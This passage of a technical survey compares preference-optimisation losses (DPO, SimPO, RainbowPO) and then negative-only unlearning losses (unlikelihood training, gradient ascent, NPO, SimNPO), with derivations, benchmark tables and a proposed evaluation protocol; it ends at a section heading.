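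In this study SimPO had a smaller hyperparameter search than DPO. At 8B the search covered one learning rate and a fixed ratio of margin to $\beta$ for SimPO, but three learning rates for DPO. DPO did best at $\beta=0.003$, well below 0.01, the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. They found SimPO 3.8 points ahead of DPO with the same two datasets and the Llama 3 base model, while the lead here, with Llama 3.1, is 0.8 points. The wider search for DPO's $\beta$ probably explains part of the difference, though the base models also differ.

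### Testing the parts of a loss separately

Most new losses change several things at once, so even a fair comparison between two of them may not show which change helped. Zhao and colleagues added components to DPO one at a time, training the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B for three passes. Two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, scored the same outputs. The table gives the change in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points.

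| Component added to DPO | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Sampling the pairs so as to favour high rewards | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Target margin | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| More weight on pairs the reference finds predictable | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Reference mixed with a fixed margin | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −2.4 | +0.4 |

Four of the six components help according to one judge and hurt according to the other. Only length normalisation has a consistent effect that is clearly larger than the noise.

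The effects also aren't additive. Mixing the reference with a margin lowered the score by 1.7 points on its own but raised it by 3.2 once length normalisation was in place. The special sampling of pairs raised the score by 1.0 on its own but lowered it by 1.1 with length normalisation. A component that fails in one loss may therefore work in another.

The combined method, RainbowPO, scored 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes, 3.3 points above SimPO, but the two were level after one pass. Zhao and colleagues added components in sequence and tuned each addition. They used the same benchmark to choose settings and to report results, which favours the method with the most settings to choose. The component table is more useful than the overall score, even though it covers only one model and one benchmark.

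### What developers of open models chose

Developers who release models have to consider compute and stability as well as chat scores. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better. This comparison favours DPO over PPO but doesn't show how either compares with reference-free losses.

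*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made to the loss. Meta added a likelihood term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response's log-probability from falling and to preserve formatting. It also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the loss. With those tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesised that this happened because the preferred and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta made neither change to raise a chat benchmark score, and the likelihood term would probably have lowered one. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, adding such a term to length-normalised DPO lowered the score by 4.4 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

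The Allen Institute for AI compared SimPO with length-normalised DPO for its Tülu 3 models and chose length-normalised DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) also reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, and that PPO scored slightly lower without much tuning. For the 70B model, the developers stored the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance to save memory.

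A later experiment on the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B checkpoint supports the same conclusion. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. DPO raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4. The gap was much larger on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark SimPO had become known for. DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4, even though the researchers had tried four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. In their 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi still ask why SimPO outperforms DPO, as if it were established that it does.

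### What else can change the order

The source of the pairs may explain part of this reversal. Meng and colleagues' instruction-tuned models learned from their own responses, while the Tülu checkpoint learned from those of two other models. Off-policy pairs, which come from other models, more often contain rejected responses to which the policy already assigns low probability, and losses differ in how strongly they lower the probability of such responses. Meng and colleagues used both kinds of pair, but always with different starting models, so their results can't separate the effect of the pairs' source from that of the starting model.

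The preference labels can affect scores more than the choice of loss. Meng and colleagues relabelled the same kind of Llama 3 responses with a stronger reward model. IPO gained 11.2 points, ORPO 9.6, DPO 7.9 and KTO, a loss that doesn't need pairs, only 1.0. DPO with the better labels scored 48.2%, above SimPO's 44.7% with the weaker ones. When one loss's score comes from an older paper and the other's from a new run, the difference can easily be due to the reward model rather than the loss.

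The measured gap between two losses depends partly on the judge's own preferences. After three passes in Zhao and colleagues' runs, SimPO led DPO by 4.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 0.8 with Llama 3 70B. Without the correction for length, the Llama judge preferred DPO, by 58.2% to 56.5%. Both judges agree with people in only about 68% of comparisons, so neither judge's results are enough to decide which loss is better. GPT-4 Turbo may also favour answers that resemble its own. In human votes on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th place after SimPO training. This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show which loss is better, because Meng and colleagues submitted no DPO version.

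Which loss works better also depends on how much tuning a developer can do. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, used about 86,000 GPU-hours to train Phi-3 Medium with DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO over wide ranges of settings. A reward model scored the responses. With the best settings, the three were close, and DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO. For runs at the 75th percentile of each search, DPO's share fell to 44.3%. Both length-normalised losses were less sensitive to imperfect settings. This finding depends on which settings the researchers included, and DPO's range went up to $\beta=0.5$, far above the values that work best elsewhere. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which proposes a rival loss, argues that SimPO's own two settings are hard to choose.

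The spreads in most of these tables come from the benchmark's limited number of prompts, not from repeated training. Gorbatovski and colleagues average their mathematics scores over four seeds, but the seeds apparently vary only the sampling of answers, since the untrained base model has a spread too. Two training runs that differ only in the order of the data could have scores further apart than the published error.

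Finally, the test models are small and old. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) appeared in September 2026 and still uses Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and SimPO's recipe for generating pairs. Using the same models makes papers easier to compare, but Gorbatovski and colleagues saw the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses widen with model size, so a ranking of losses found at 8 billion parameters may not hold at several hundred billion. AlpacaEval 2 is also becoming too easy to show differences between losses. Gemma 2 9B beat the benchmark's baseline 72% of the time in 2024, and a current model would win far more often whichever loss its developers used.

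### A minimum protocol

A developer choosing between two losses can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. Start both losses from the same checkpoint, with the same pairs, labels and chat template. If possible, repeat the comparison with a second set of pairs, so that one set comes from the model itself and the other from different models.
2. Give each loss the same number of runs, for example 20, covering the learning rate and the number of passes as well as the loss's own settings. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range. Report the median run along with the best.
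3. Include DPO with $\beta$ down to about 0.003, and length-normalised DPO. A new loss that beats only DPO at $\beta=0.1$ has not beaten much.
4. Choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.
5. Train the chosen setting with at least three seeds, changing the order of the data each time.
6. Compare the two models' answers directly, in both orders, with two judges from different developers. Report answer lengths and win rates with and without a correction for length, and have people check a sample of a few hundred pairs.
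7. Test abilities that the preference data do not cover, such as mathematics and code with checkable answers, factual knowledge, refusal of unsafe requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, for instance 2 points, and discard any setting that exceeds it before looking at chat scores.
8. If reinforcement learning will follow, run it from both models and compare the results. In Tülu 3, that stage raised the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, enough to hide or reverse a small difference between two preference losses.

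The number of prompts limits how small a difference such a comparison can detect. At the usual 5% significance level, 805 prompts give about an 80% chance of detecting a true head-to-head win rate of 55%, but the same chance of detecting a 53% win rate requires about 2,200.

Comparing two losses on two sets of pairs, with 20 search runs and two extra seeds for each combination, takes 88 runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed 3 to 6 hours per run on eight A100 GPUs, so 88 runs would take 11 to 22 days on one such machine. A developer with less compute should shorten the search equally for both losses and keep the repeated seeds, because without them a difference of two or three points can't be distinguished from chance.

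## Suppressing a response when there is no replacement for it

Every preference loss compared so far needs a preferred response. A developer who wants a model to stop reciting a private address, or repeating a phrase, often has only the text to suppress. Negative-only losses lower the probability of such text without specifying what should replace it. The main ones are unlikelihood training (2019), gradient ascent, and NPO (2024), which followed after gradient ascent had proved hard to control. They differ mostly in how strongly they keep lowering a response's probability once it is already unlikely.

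### Unlikelihood training against repetition

Language models often repeat themselves, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty on repeated tokens to ordinary training. At position $t$, the penalised set $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token $x_t$. The loss is

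$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The sum is the unlikelihood term, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. This term falls towards its lower bound of zero as the penalised tokens become improbable. Its gradient also shrinks, since the derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01.

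Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of four-word sequences in its greedy continuations that were repeats. The share fell from 44.2% with ordinary training to 28.3% with the penalty, compared with 0.6% in human text. In a second stage, the model wrote its own continuations, and the loss penalised the tokens inside repeated sequences. After 1,500 updates, about half of which used this second loss, the share was 5.8%. When text was generated with beam search, crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons. Ordinary likelihood training ran alongside the penalty in both stages, so the experiment shows little about what the penalty would do alone.

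Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that the unlikelihood term also raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, those neither correct nor penalised. This is true of the term by itself, but when the likelihood term is included with $\alpha=1$ and a single token is penalised, the irrelevant logits rise only if that token's probability is above 0.5. When several tokens are penalised, the unlikelihood term can even raise the logit of one of them if another has a probability above 0.5.

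The alternative compares each penalised token with the correct one and leaves the other logits alone. In GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, repeated four-token sequences made up 50.9% of greedy text after ordinary training, 14.4% after both stages of unlikelihood training and 0.8% with the alternative. However, the alternative also raised perplexity on short passages from 26 to 64. The second stage of unlikelihood training needed a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. At the higher rate the model collapsed into repeating single tokens, even though the gradient of the unlikelihood penalty shrinks as the penalised token becomes less likely.

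### Gradient ascent on the forget set

Comparing a penalised token with a correct one is impossible when there is no correct one, which is the usual situation in unlearning. Gradient ascent simply reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Raising the loss on these examples is meant to roughly undo the training that lowered it. But the negated loss, which this method minimises, has no lower bound. A response with probability $10^{-10}$ contributes −23, and one with probability $10^{-100}$ contributes −230.

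Zhang and colleagues show what this does to the updates in a softmax classifier, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(\theta x)$, which has a weight vector $\theta_l$ for each class $l$. For an example with label $y$, which the model gives probability $p$, the gradient for that label's weights is

$$\nabla_{\theta_y}\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=(1-p)\,x$$

Gradient ascent on a memorised example with $p=0.99$ starts with a small gradient, because the factor $1-p$ is only 0.01. By the time the example is forgotten, the factor is close to 1, and it stays there for as long as training continues. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model learns the right answer.

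In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, gradient ascent soon reduced model utility to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too. This metric compares the model with a retrained one, which gives ordinary, fluent wrong answers about authors it has never seen, and continued gradient ascent makes the two easy to tell apart. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth update. A developer could stop there, but the best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

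In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 10% of the TOFU authors. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model wrote the word "always" hundreds of times. Its scores for the probability of the old answer, word overlap and an inverted truth ratio were all 0.00, which is perfect forgetting on these measures.

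Collapse also has a theoretical explanation. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Garg and colleagues proved that gradient ascent drives the logits in a transformer's feedforward layers towards infinity, so weights and gradients grow without bound. The squeezing effect adds to the harm because it is strongest for responses that are already unlikely, and gradient ascent makes most of its updates on those.

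### Deriving NPO from DPO

NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent and adds a weight that fades. Zhang and colleagues started from the DPO loss for one pair, $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$, divided by $\beta$. A forget set has no $y_w$, so they deleted its implicit reward and treated each forget-set answer $y$ as the rejected response. Writing $R=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the log-ratio and doubling the result gives

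$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta R)\big]=\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The factor of 2 makes the first update the same size as in gradient ascent.

Deleting the preferred response from DPO's loss to obtain NPO is a heuristic. With only one response per prompt, the partition function $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, and NPO omits it, so NPO does not inherit DPO's link to an optimal KL-penalised policy. NPO's loss equals DPO's for an imaginary pair whose preferred response always keeps its reference probability. Because no such response exists in the data, the loss does not determine which other responses gain the probability that the suppressed response loses.

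The loss is always positive, because the expression inside the last logarithm is always greater than 1, and it tends to zero as the response's probability tends to zero. At the start of training, $R=0$ and the loss is $\frac2\beta\log 2$, or 13.9 with $\beta=0.1$.

As $\beta$ tends to zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, $\log\frac{1+e^{\beta R}}{2}$ is approximately $\beta R/2$, so

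$$\frac2\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta R}\big)-\frac2\beta\log2\;\longrightarrow\;R$$

$R$ is the gradient ascent loss minus the reference's log-probability, which is constant, so the gradients become equal too. A developer who makes $\beta$ very small so that the model forgets more thoroughly therefore loses the protection that NPO was designed to provide.

### How the push fades

The NPO gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

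$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}=2\,\sigma(\beta R)$$

The table compares the two losses with $\beta=0.1$. The gradient ascent column shows the change in the loss since the start of training.

| Log-ratio $R$ | Gradient ascent: loss change | Gradient ascent: weight | NPO: loss | NPO: weight |
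|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 |
| −20 | −20 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| −50 | −50 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| −100 | −100 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, state that when a response becomes much less likely than under the reference, the NPO loss is approximately $-\beta^{-1}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and so grows without bound, as in gradient ascent. This contradicts the formula they correctly give just before, under which the loss approaches zero. If a response's log-probability falls from −10 to −60 with $\beta=0.1$, their approximation gives 600, while the loss is 0.13. If the loss did grow as the response was forgotten, minimising it would teach the model the response again. The error may come from their treating gradient ascent as maximising a loss, whereas training minimises the NPO loss. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*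 (2026) correctly calls NPO a bounded objective.

Unlikelihood can be included in the same comparison if the response is a single token. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes down that token's logit, starting from a probability of 0.9.

| Probability now | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | NPO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
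| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1.00 | 0.40 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on tokens that the model is confident about, and the push weakens quickly as their probability falls. With $\beta=1$, NPO's push weakens almost as fast once the token is unlikely. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO hardly differs from gradient ascent until the token's probability is very small. The usual $\beta$ works because responses have many tokens, whose log-ratios add up. A 50-token response reaches a total log-ratio of $R=-50$ when each token has become only 2.7 times less likely.

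NPO gives all the tokens in a response the same weight, which can stop training too early on some of them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, including an author's name, and a word at the start has lost 50 units of log-probability while the other tokens are unchanged. The weight for the whole answer is then 0.013, so further updates barely affect the author's name. Weighted gradient ascent, a later variant that Li and colleagues describe, weights each token by its own probability raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, this is close to the 2019 unlikelihood term.

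### Linear against logarithmic drift

To estimate roughly how much the fading weight slows training, suppose each step lowers a response's log-probability by exactly the weight. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 1 per step. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO lowers it by about 29 after 100 steps, 53 after 1,000 and 76 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in steps adds only about 23, so NPO would need about 110,000 steps to reach the reduction of 100 that gradient ascent reaches in 100 steps.

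Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression with two classes, $\pi_\theta(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$, trained by plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- the number of forget examples $n$ is no larger than the number of weights, and the inputs are linearly independent;
- the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive constants, and the starting weights are bounded;
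- inputs are nearly orthogonal, with inner products between different examples of at most a constant divided by $n$;
- for NPO, $\eta$ is at most 1.

Let $D_t$ be the square root of the summed squared changes in the logits of the forget examples after $t$ steps. Then there are positive constants such that, for all $t\geq1$,

$$\text{gradient ascent:}\quad C_1\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n}\le D_t\le C_2\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n}$$

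$$\text{NPO:}\quad C_3\sqrt n\,\log\Big(1+C_4\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big)\le D_t\le C_3\sqrt n\,\log\Big(1+C_5\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big)$$

The distance travelled grows linearly with $t$ under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Near-orthogonality allows the proof to track each example's logit separately. Under gradient ascent, the logit moves by a roughly constant amount per step. Under NPO, the step shrinks like $e^{-\beta u}$, where $u$ is the distance already travelled, so $u$ grows like $\frac1\beta\log(1+\beta ct)$ for some constant $c$.

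The NPO loss has a lower bound, but minimising it still pushes the response's log-probability towards minus infinity. The loss would equal zero only if the response had a probability of exactly zero, and no finite weights produce that. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the weights keep changing. Ordinary logistic regression behaves the same way on linearly separable data, where the loss tends to zero while the weights grow without limit. A bounded loss therefore slows this process, but a developer still has to decide when to stop training.

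The theorem also doesn't cover retained knowledge. It bounds movement on the forget examples, in a model whose features are fixed and whose examples barely interact. In a language model, forget-set answers share words, grammar and parameters with everything else the model writes. The optimiser also matters, because AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used on TOFU, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the weights on all forget examples shrink together, that division partly cancels the shrinkage, particularly in a long run.

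### The comparison of 2024 and what came after

Zhang and colleagues first tested the losses on synthetic data with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. The model had 128 trainable weights on top of fixed random features. They measured its KL divergence from a retrained model on each set over 2,000 steps. Gradient ascent and NPO both came very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. After that, gradient ascent diverged on the retain set, even with an added loss on the retain examples. NPO with the same added loss drifted slowly and then levelled off.

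The learning rate for each method was chosen by search. NPO ran at $5\times10^{-3}$, ten times the rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ that gradient ascent needed to stay stable. Lowering $\beta$ brought NPO's path closer to that of gradient ascent, as expected from the limit $\beta \to 0$.

The TOFU experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, with ten passes over the forget set and five seeds. Some versions of gradient ascent reached a forget quality above 0.05 on the 1% task, but none did on the 5% or 10% task. NPO passed that threshold on the 5% task, and on the 10% task only NPO with a retain loss passed it while keeping most of the model's utility. The results show each method at the pass with its best forget quality, which favours gradient ascent because its peak was brief.

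The KL divergence from the starting model on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under negative preference optimisation (NPO). Unlearning worked best at moderate values, which counts against earlier methods that tried to maximise this divergence directly.

These results established NPO as the standard baseline, but they come from one benchmark and a model released in 2023. Later comparisons cover other data and are less favourable. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the 10% TOFU task with a retain loss added to both methods. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports results for news articles from the MUSE benchmark, without a retain loss. Gu and colleagues tested the removal of hazardous biological knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, as did Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable LLM Unlearning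 Through Reasoning*. The table shows how much of what the models should retain was left after unlearning. Gu and colleagues' gradient ascent figure comes from a version with a retain loss.

| Source | What the score measures | Before | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Retained questions answered correctly | 94% | 22% | 54% |
| *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* | Knowledge of retained news | 55.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
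| Gu and colleagues | General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| Liao and colleagues | Readability out of 10 on unrelated questions | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

NPO did better than gradient ascent in two of the four tests and about the same in the other two, but it did serious damage in all four. Some of the damage may come from poor settings, since Gu and colleagues downloaded their NPO model instead of training it. But the model collapsed completely in the news test, which fits the theory, because slower drift still ruins a model if training goes on long enough.

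Even where NPO preserved more knowledge, the model's answers about the forgotten material were often unusable. In Xu and colleagues' TOFU runs, GPT-4o rated the fluency of these answers at 1.25 out of 5, compared with 1.03 for gradient ascent and 4.88 before unlearning.

### Whether irrelevant tokens gain the lost probability

Gu and colleagues' second objection to NPO resembles the one Jiang and colleagues raised against unlikelihood training. The loss depends only on the response's probability, which training can lower either by reducing the logits of the response's tokens or by raising the logits of unrelated ones. Gu and colleagues argue that NPO therefore encourages the model to choose irrelevant tokens with great confidence.

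The objection fails if each logit can move freely. The logits of the other tokens then rise in proportion to their current probabilities, as in the squeezing effect, so the logit of an irrelevant word with a probability of $10^{-6}$ barely rises.

The objection is stronger in a real network, where the logits are all computed from the same hidden vector. Suppose the old answer, a plausible alternative and an irrelevant word have output vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (0, −4). Once the old answer is nearly gone and the alternative has most of the probability, a step of size 1 moves the hidden vector by (0, −2). This raises the alternative's logit by 2 and the irrelevant word's by 8. If the irrelevant word's logit started 12 below the alternative's, it would catch up in two steps. Gradient ascent takes these late steps at full size. At a log-ratio of −50, NPO with $\beta=0.1$ makes them about 75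 times smaller, but in the same direction.

When training suppresses a response, the lost probability can go to a paraphrase of it. On TOFU, Li and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model which language one author writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, so by that measure the model had forgotten, but it still stated the fact. Li and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which the lost probability moves to the next most likely responses, which are usually paraphrases of the memorised answer.

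Gu and colleagues' test supports their objection. They gave models five-option questions about the forgotten material, with "I don't know" always as option E. NPO training moved probability to the letter E, whatever it stood for, so choosing it was not an admission of ignorance. Llama 3 8B chose E 12% of the time before unlearning and 71% after NPO, and the NPO model still chose it 71% of the time when they replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". In a control with the options in random order, NPO models chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

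NPO sometimes raises the probability of irrelevant tokens, and the weight that distinguishes it from gradient ascent does not affect which tokens become more likely. A model that assigns the old answer a low probability may instead produce a paraphrase of it, a meaningless letter or a page of repeated symbols. To find out which, a developer has to generate answers to the forget-set questions and read them.

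## Removing the reference from the negative loss

NPO needs a frozen copy of the starting model because its weight depends on how each response's probability compares with its probability before unlearning. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argued that this comparison spreads the training effort badly. They proposed SimNPO (simple NPO), which instead scores a response by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does in preference training. Three of NPO's four developers worked on SimNPO. It did better than NPO in their tests, but later comparisons are mixed. Much of the early gain probably comes from dividing by length rather than removing the reference.

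### The case against the reference

Fan and colleagues call the problem reference model bias. They see it in how NPO treats responses that differ in length or in how well the model has memorised them, and in the first steps of training.

To test the effect of answer length, they split TOFU's 5% forget set of 200 questions into a short-answer half and a long-answer half. After NPO, forget quality was 0.58 on the short answers and 0.81 on the long ones. This is weak evidence that length matters, because both values are far above the 0.05 threshold.

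They support the length argument with a simplified calculation. After training time $t$, each token in a response of $|y|$ tokens has lost on average

$$\frac{1}{\beta|y|}\log\big(1+2\beta|y|^2t\big)$$

in log-probability. Long responses fall faster at first, but the same formula reverses the order later. With $\beta=0.1$, a 5-token response has lost 0.8 per token at $t=0.1$ and a 20-token response 1.1. By $t=1$ the losses are 3.6 and 2.2. NPO therefore neglects short responses only early in training, and afterwards pushes them further down than long ones.

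At the start of training, NPO gives every response a weight of exactly 1, because the policy and the reference are identical. The weights can differ only once the policy has moved. This also corrects the memorisation argument by Fan and colleagues, who write that a strongly memorised response gets a smaller weight because the reference gives it a high probability. Suppose two 20-token answers start with log-probabilities of −2 (memorised) and −40 (barely learned), and training brings both to −42. The model is now equally unlikely to write either, but with $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight is 0.036 for the first and 0.90 for the second, so NPO keeps pushing hard on the answer that the model had barely learned.

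An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this version of the argument. They fine-tuned a model on only half of the 5% forget set, then used NPO and SimNPO to unlearn both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half used for fine-tuning and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO's was 0.70 on both. Model utility was 0.57 with SimNPO and 0.49 with NPO. This problem should be much milder in the standard TOFU task, where the model is trained on every forget-set answer equally often, but a real forget set is more likely to mix familiar and unfamiliar text.

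The last criticism is that NPO's weights stay close to 1 during the first pass over the data, so training during that pass resembles gradient ascent. In Fan and colleagues' runs, NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early passes.

### From NPO to SimNPO

Fan and colleagues consider removing the reference by setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}=0$ in NPO's gradient, which reduces NPO to gradient ascent. The weight $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$ becomes 2 whatever the policy's probability, so it does not shrink as that probability falls. They give the constant as 1, but the difference only rescales the step.

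Setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}=1$ instead leaves a weight that does fade, $2\sigma(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x))$, but it can be negligible from the start. A 100-token passage with an average log-probability of −2 has a total of −200, and with $\beta=0.1$ its weight is about $4\times10^{-9}$. The model would never unlearn it. Dividing the log-probability by length keeps the weight in a usable range, and this gives the SimNPO loss:

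$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

As before, $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability per token and $p_\theta(y)=e^{\ell_\theta(y)}$. With $\gamma=0$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2\,p_\theta(y)^\beta}{1+p_\theta(y)^\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

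The first factor shrinks as the response becomes less likely, and the second divides the weight by the number of tokens in the response. With $\beta=2.5$ and an average log-probability of −0.1, the first factor is 0.876, so the full weight is 0.044 for a 20-token response and 0.175 for a 5-token one. This weight applies to every token, so the total is 0.876 for both responses. At the start of training, NPO gives the longer response four times the total weight of the shorter one.

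SimNPO also gives the memorised answer a larger starting weight than the barely known one, 0.044 compared with 0.0007. When both answers reach a log-probability of −42, both weights are 0.0005.

The margin $\gamma$ comes from SimPO and delays the fading, because the first factor becomes $2\sigma(\beta\ell_\theta(y)+\gamma)$. With $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0$, this factor falls to 0.24 when the per-token probability is 0.45. With $\gamma=2$, the probability has to drop to 0.20 before the factor is that small. Since the loss contains no second response, the margin only pushes the unwanted one further down. Fan and colleagues found that larger margins lowered model utility at every $\beta$ and that $\gamma=0$ gave the best balance, so they normally set it to zero.

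### The first results

Fan and colleagues first compared the losses on artificial sequences with known statistics. Each sequence was a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains to retain moved mostly among states 1 to 3, and the two groups to forget moved among states 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on the sequences, then ran 50 unlearning steps with each loss.

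When one forget group had sequences of 20 states and the other had sequences of 5, NPO damaged the retained chains more than SimNPO did for the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences. When all sequences had 20 states but the original training had left out one forget group, NPO affected the two groups more unequally than SimNPO did. Each loss had its own $\beta$, chosen by grid search, so a poor $\beta$ for NPO is unlikely to explain these differences.

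The benchmark results use models of about 7 billion parameters. Both losses ran with an added loss on the retain set.

| Test | Measure | Before | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% | Forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, 5% | Model utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU, 10% | Forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU, 10% | Model utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE News | Privacy leakage (0 is ideal) | −98.71 | 108.91 | 72.93 |
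| MUSE News | Knowledge of retained news | 54.31 | 37.58 | 39.65 |
| MUSE Books | Knowledge of retained text | 67.01 | 23.71 | 48.27 |
| WMDP | General knowledge (MMLU) | 59% | 44% | 48% |

The lead in forget quality on the 5% task is smaller than it looks. With 200 questions, p-values of 0.99 and 0.79 mean that the cumulative truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retrained models differ by at most about 4 and 6.5 percentage points, respectively. Utility differs by only 0.01 between the two methods.

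Model utility also does not reflect much of the damage. On the 10% task, the word overlap between SimNPO's answers about retained authors and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54, but its utility equals the starting model's because higher scores on questions about real authors offset the loss. On the 5% task, both models answered a question about one author's style by repeating the word "running".

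Privacy leakage measures how well an attacker can tell forget-set texts from texts the model has never seen, relative to the same attack on a retrained model, which would score zero. The starting model scored far below zero. The models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO both scored far above zero, but SimNPO was closer to it. SimNPO's clearest gain over NPO is on MUSE Books, where it kept about twice as much of the knowledge that the model was meant to retain.

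### Length normalisation or the missing reference

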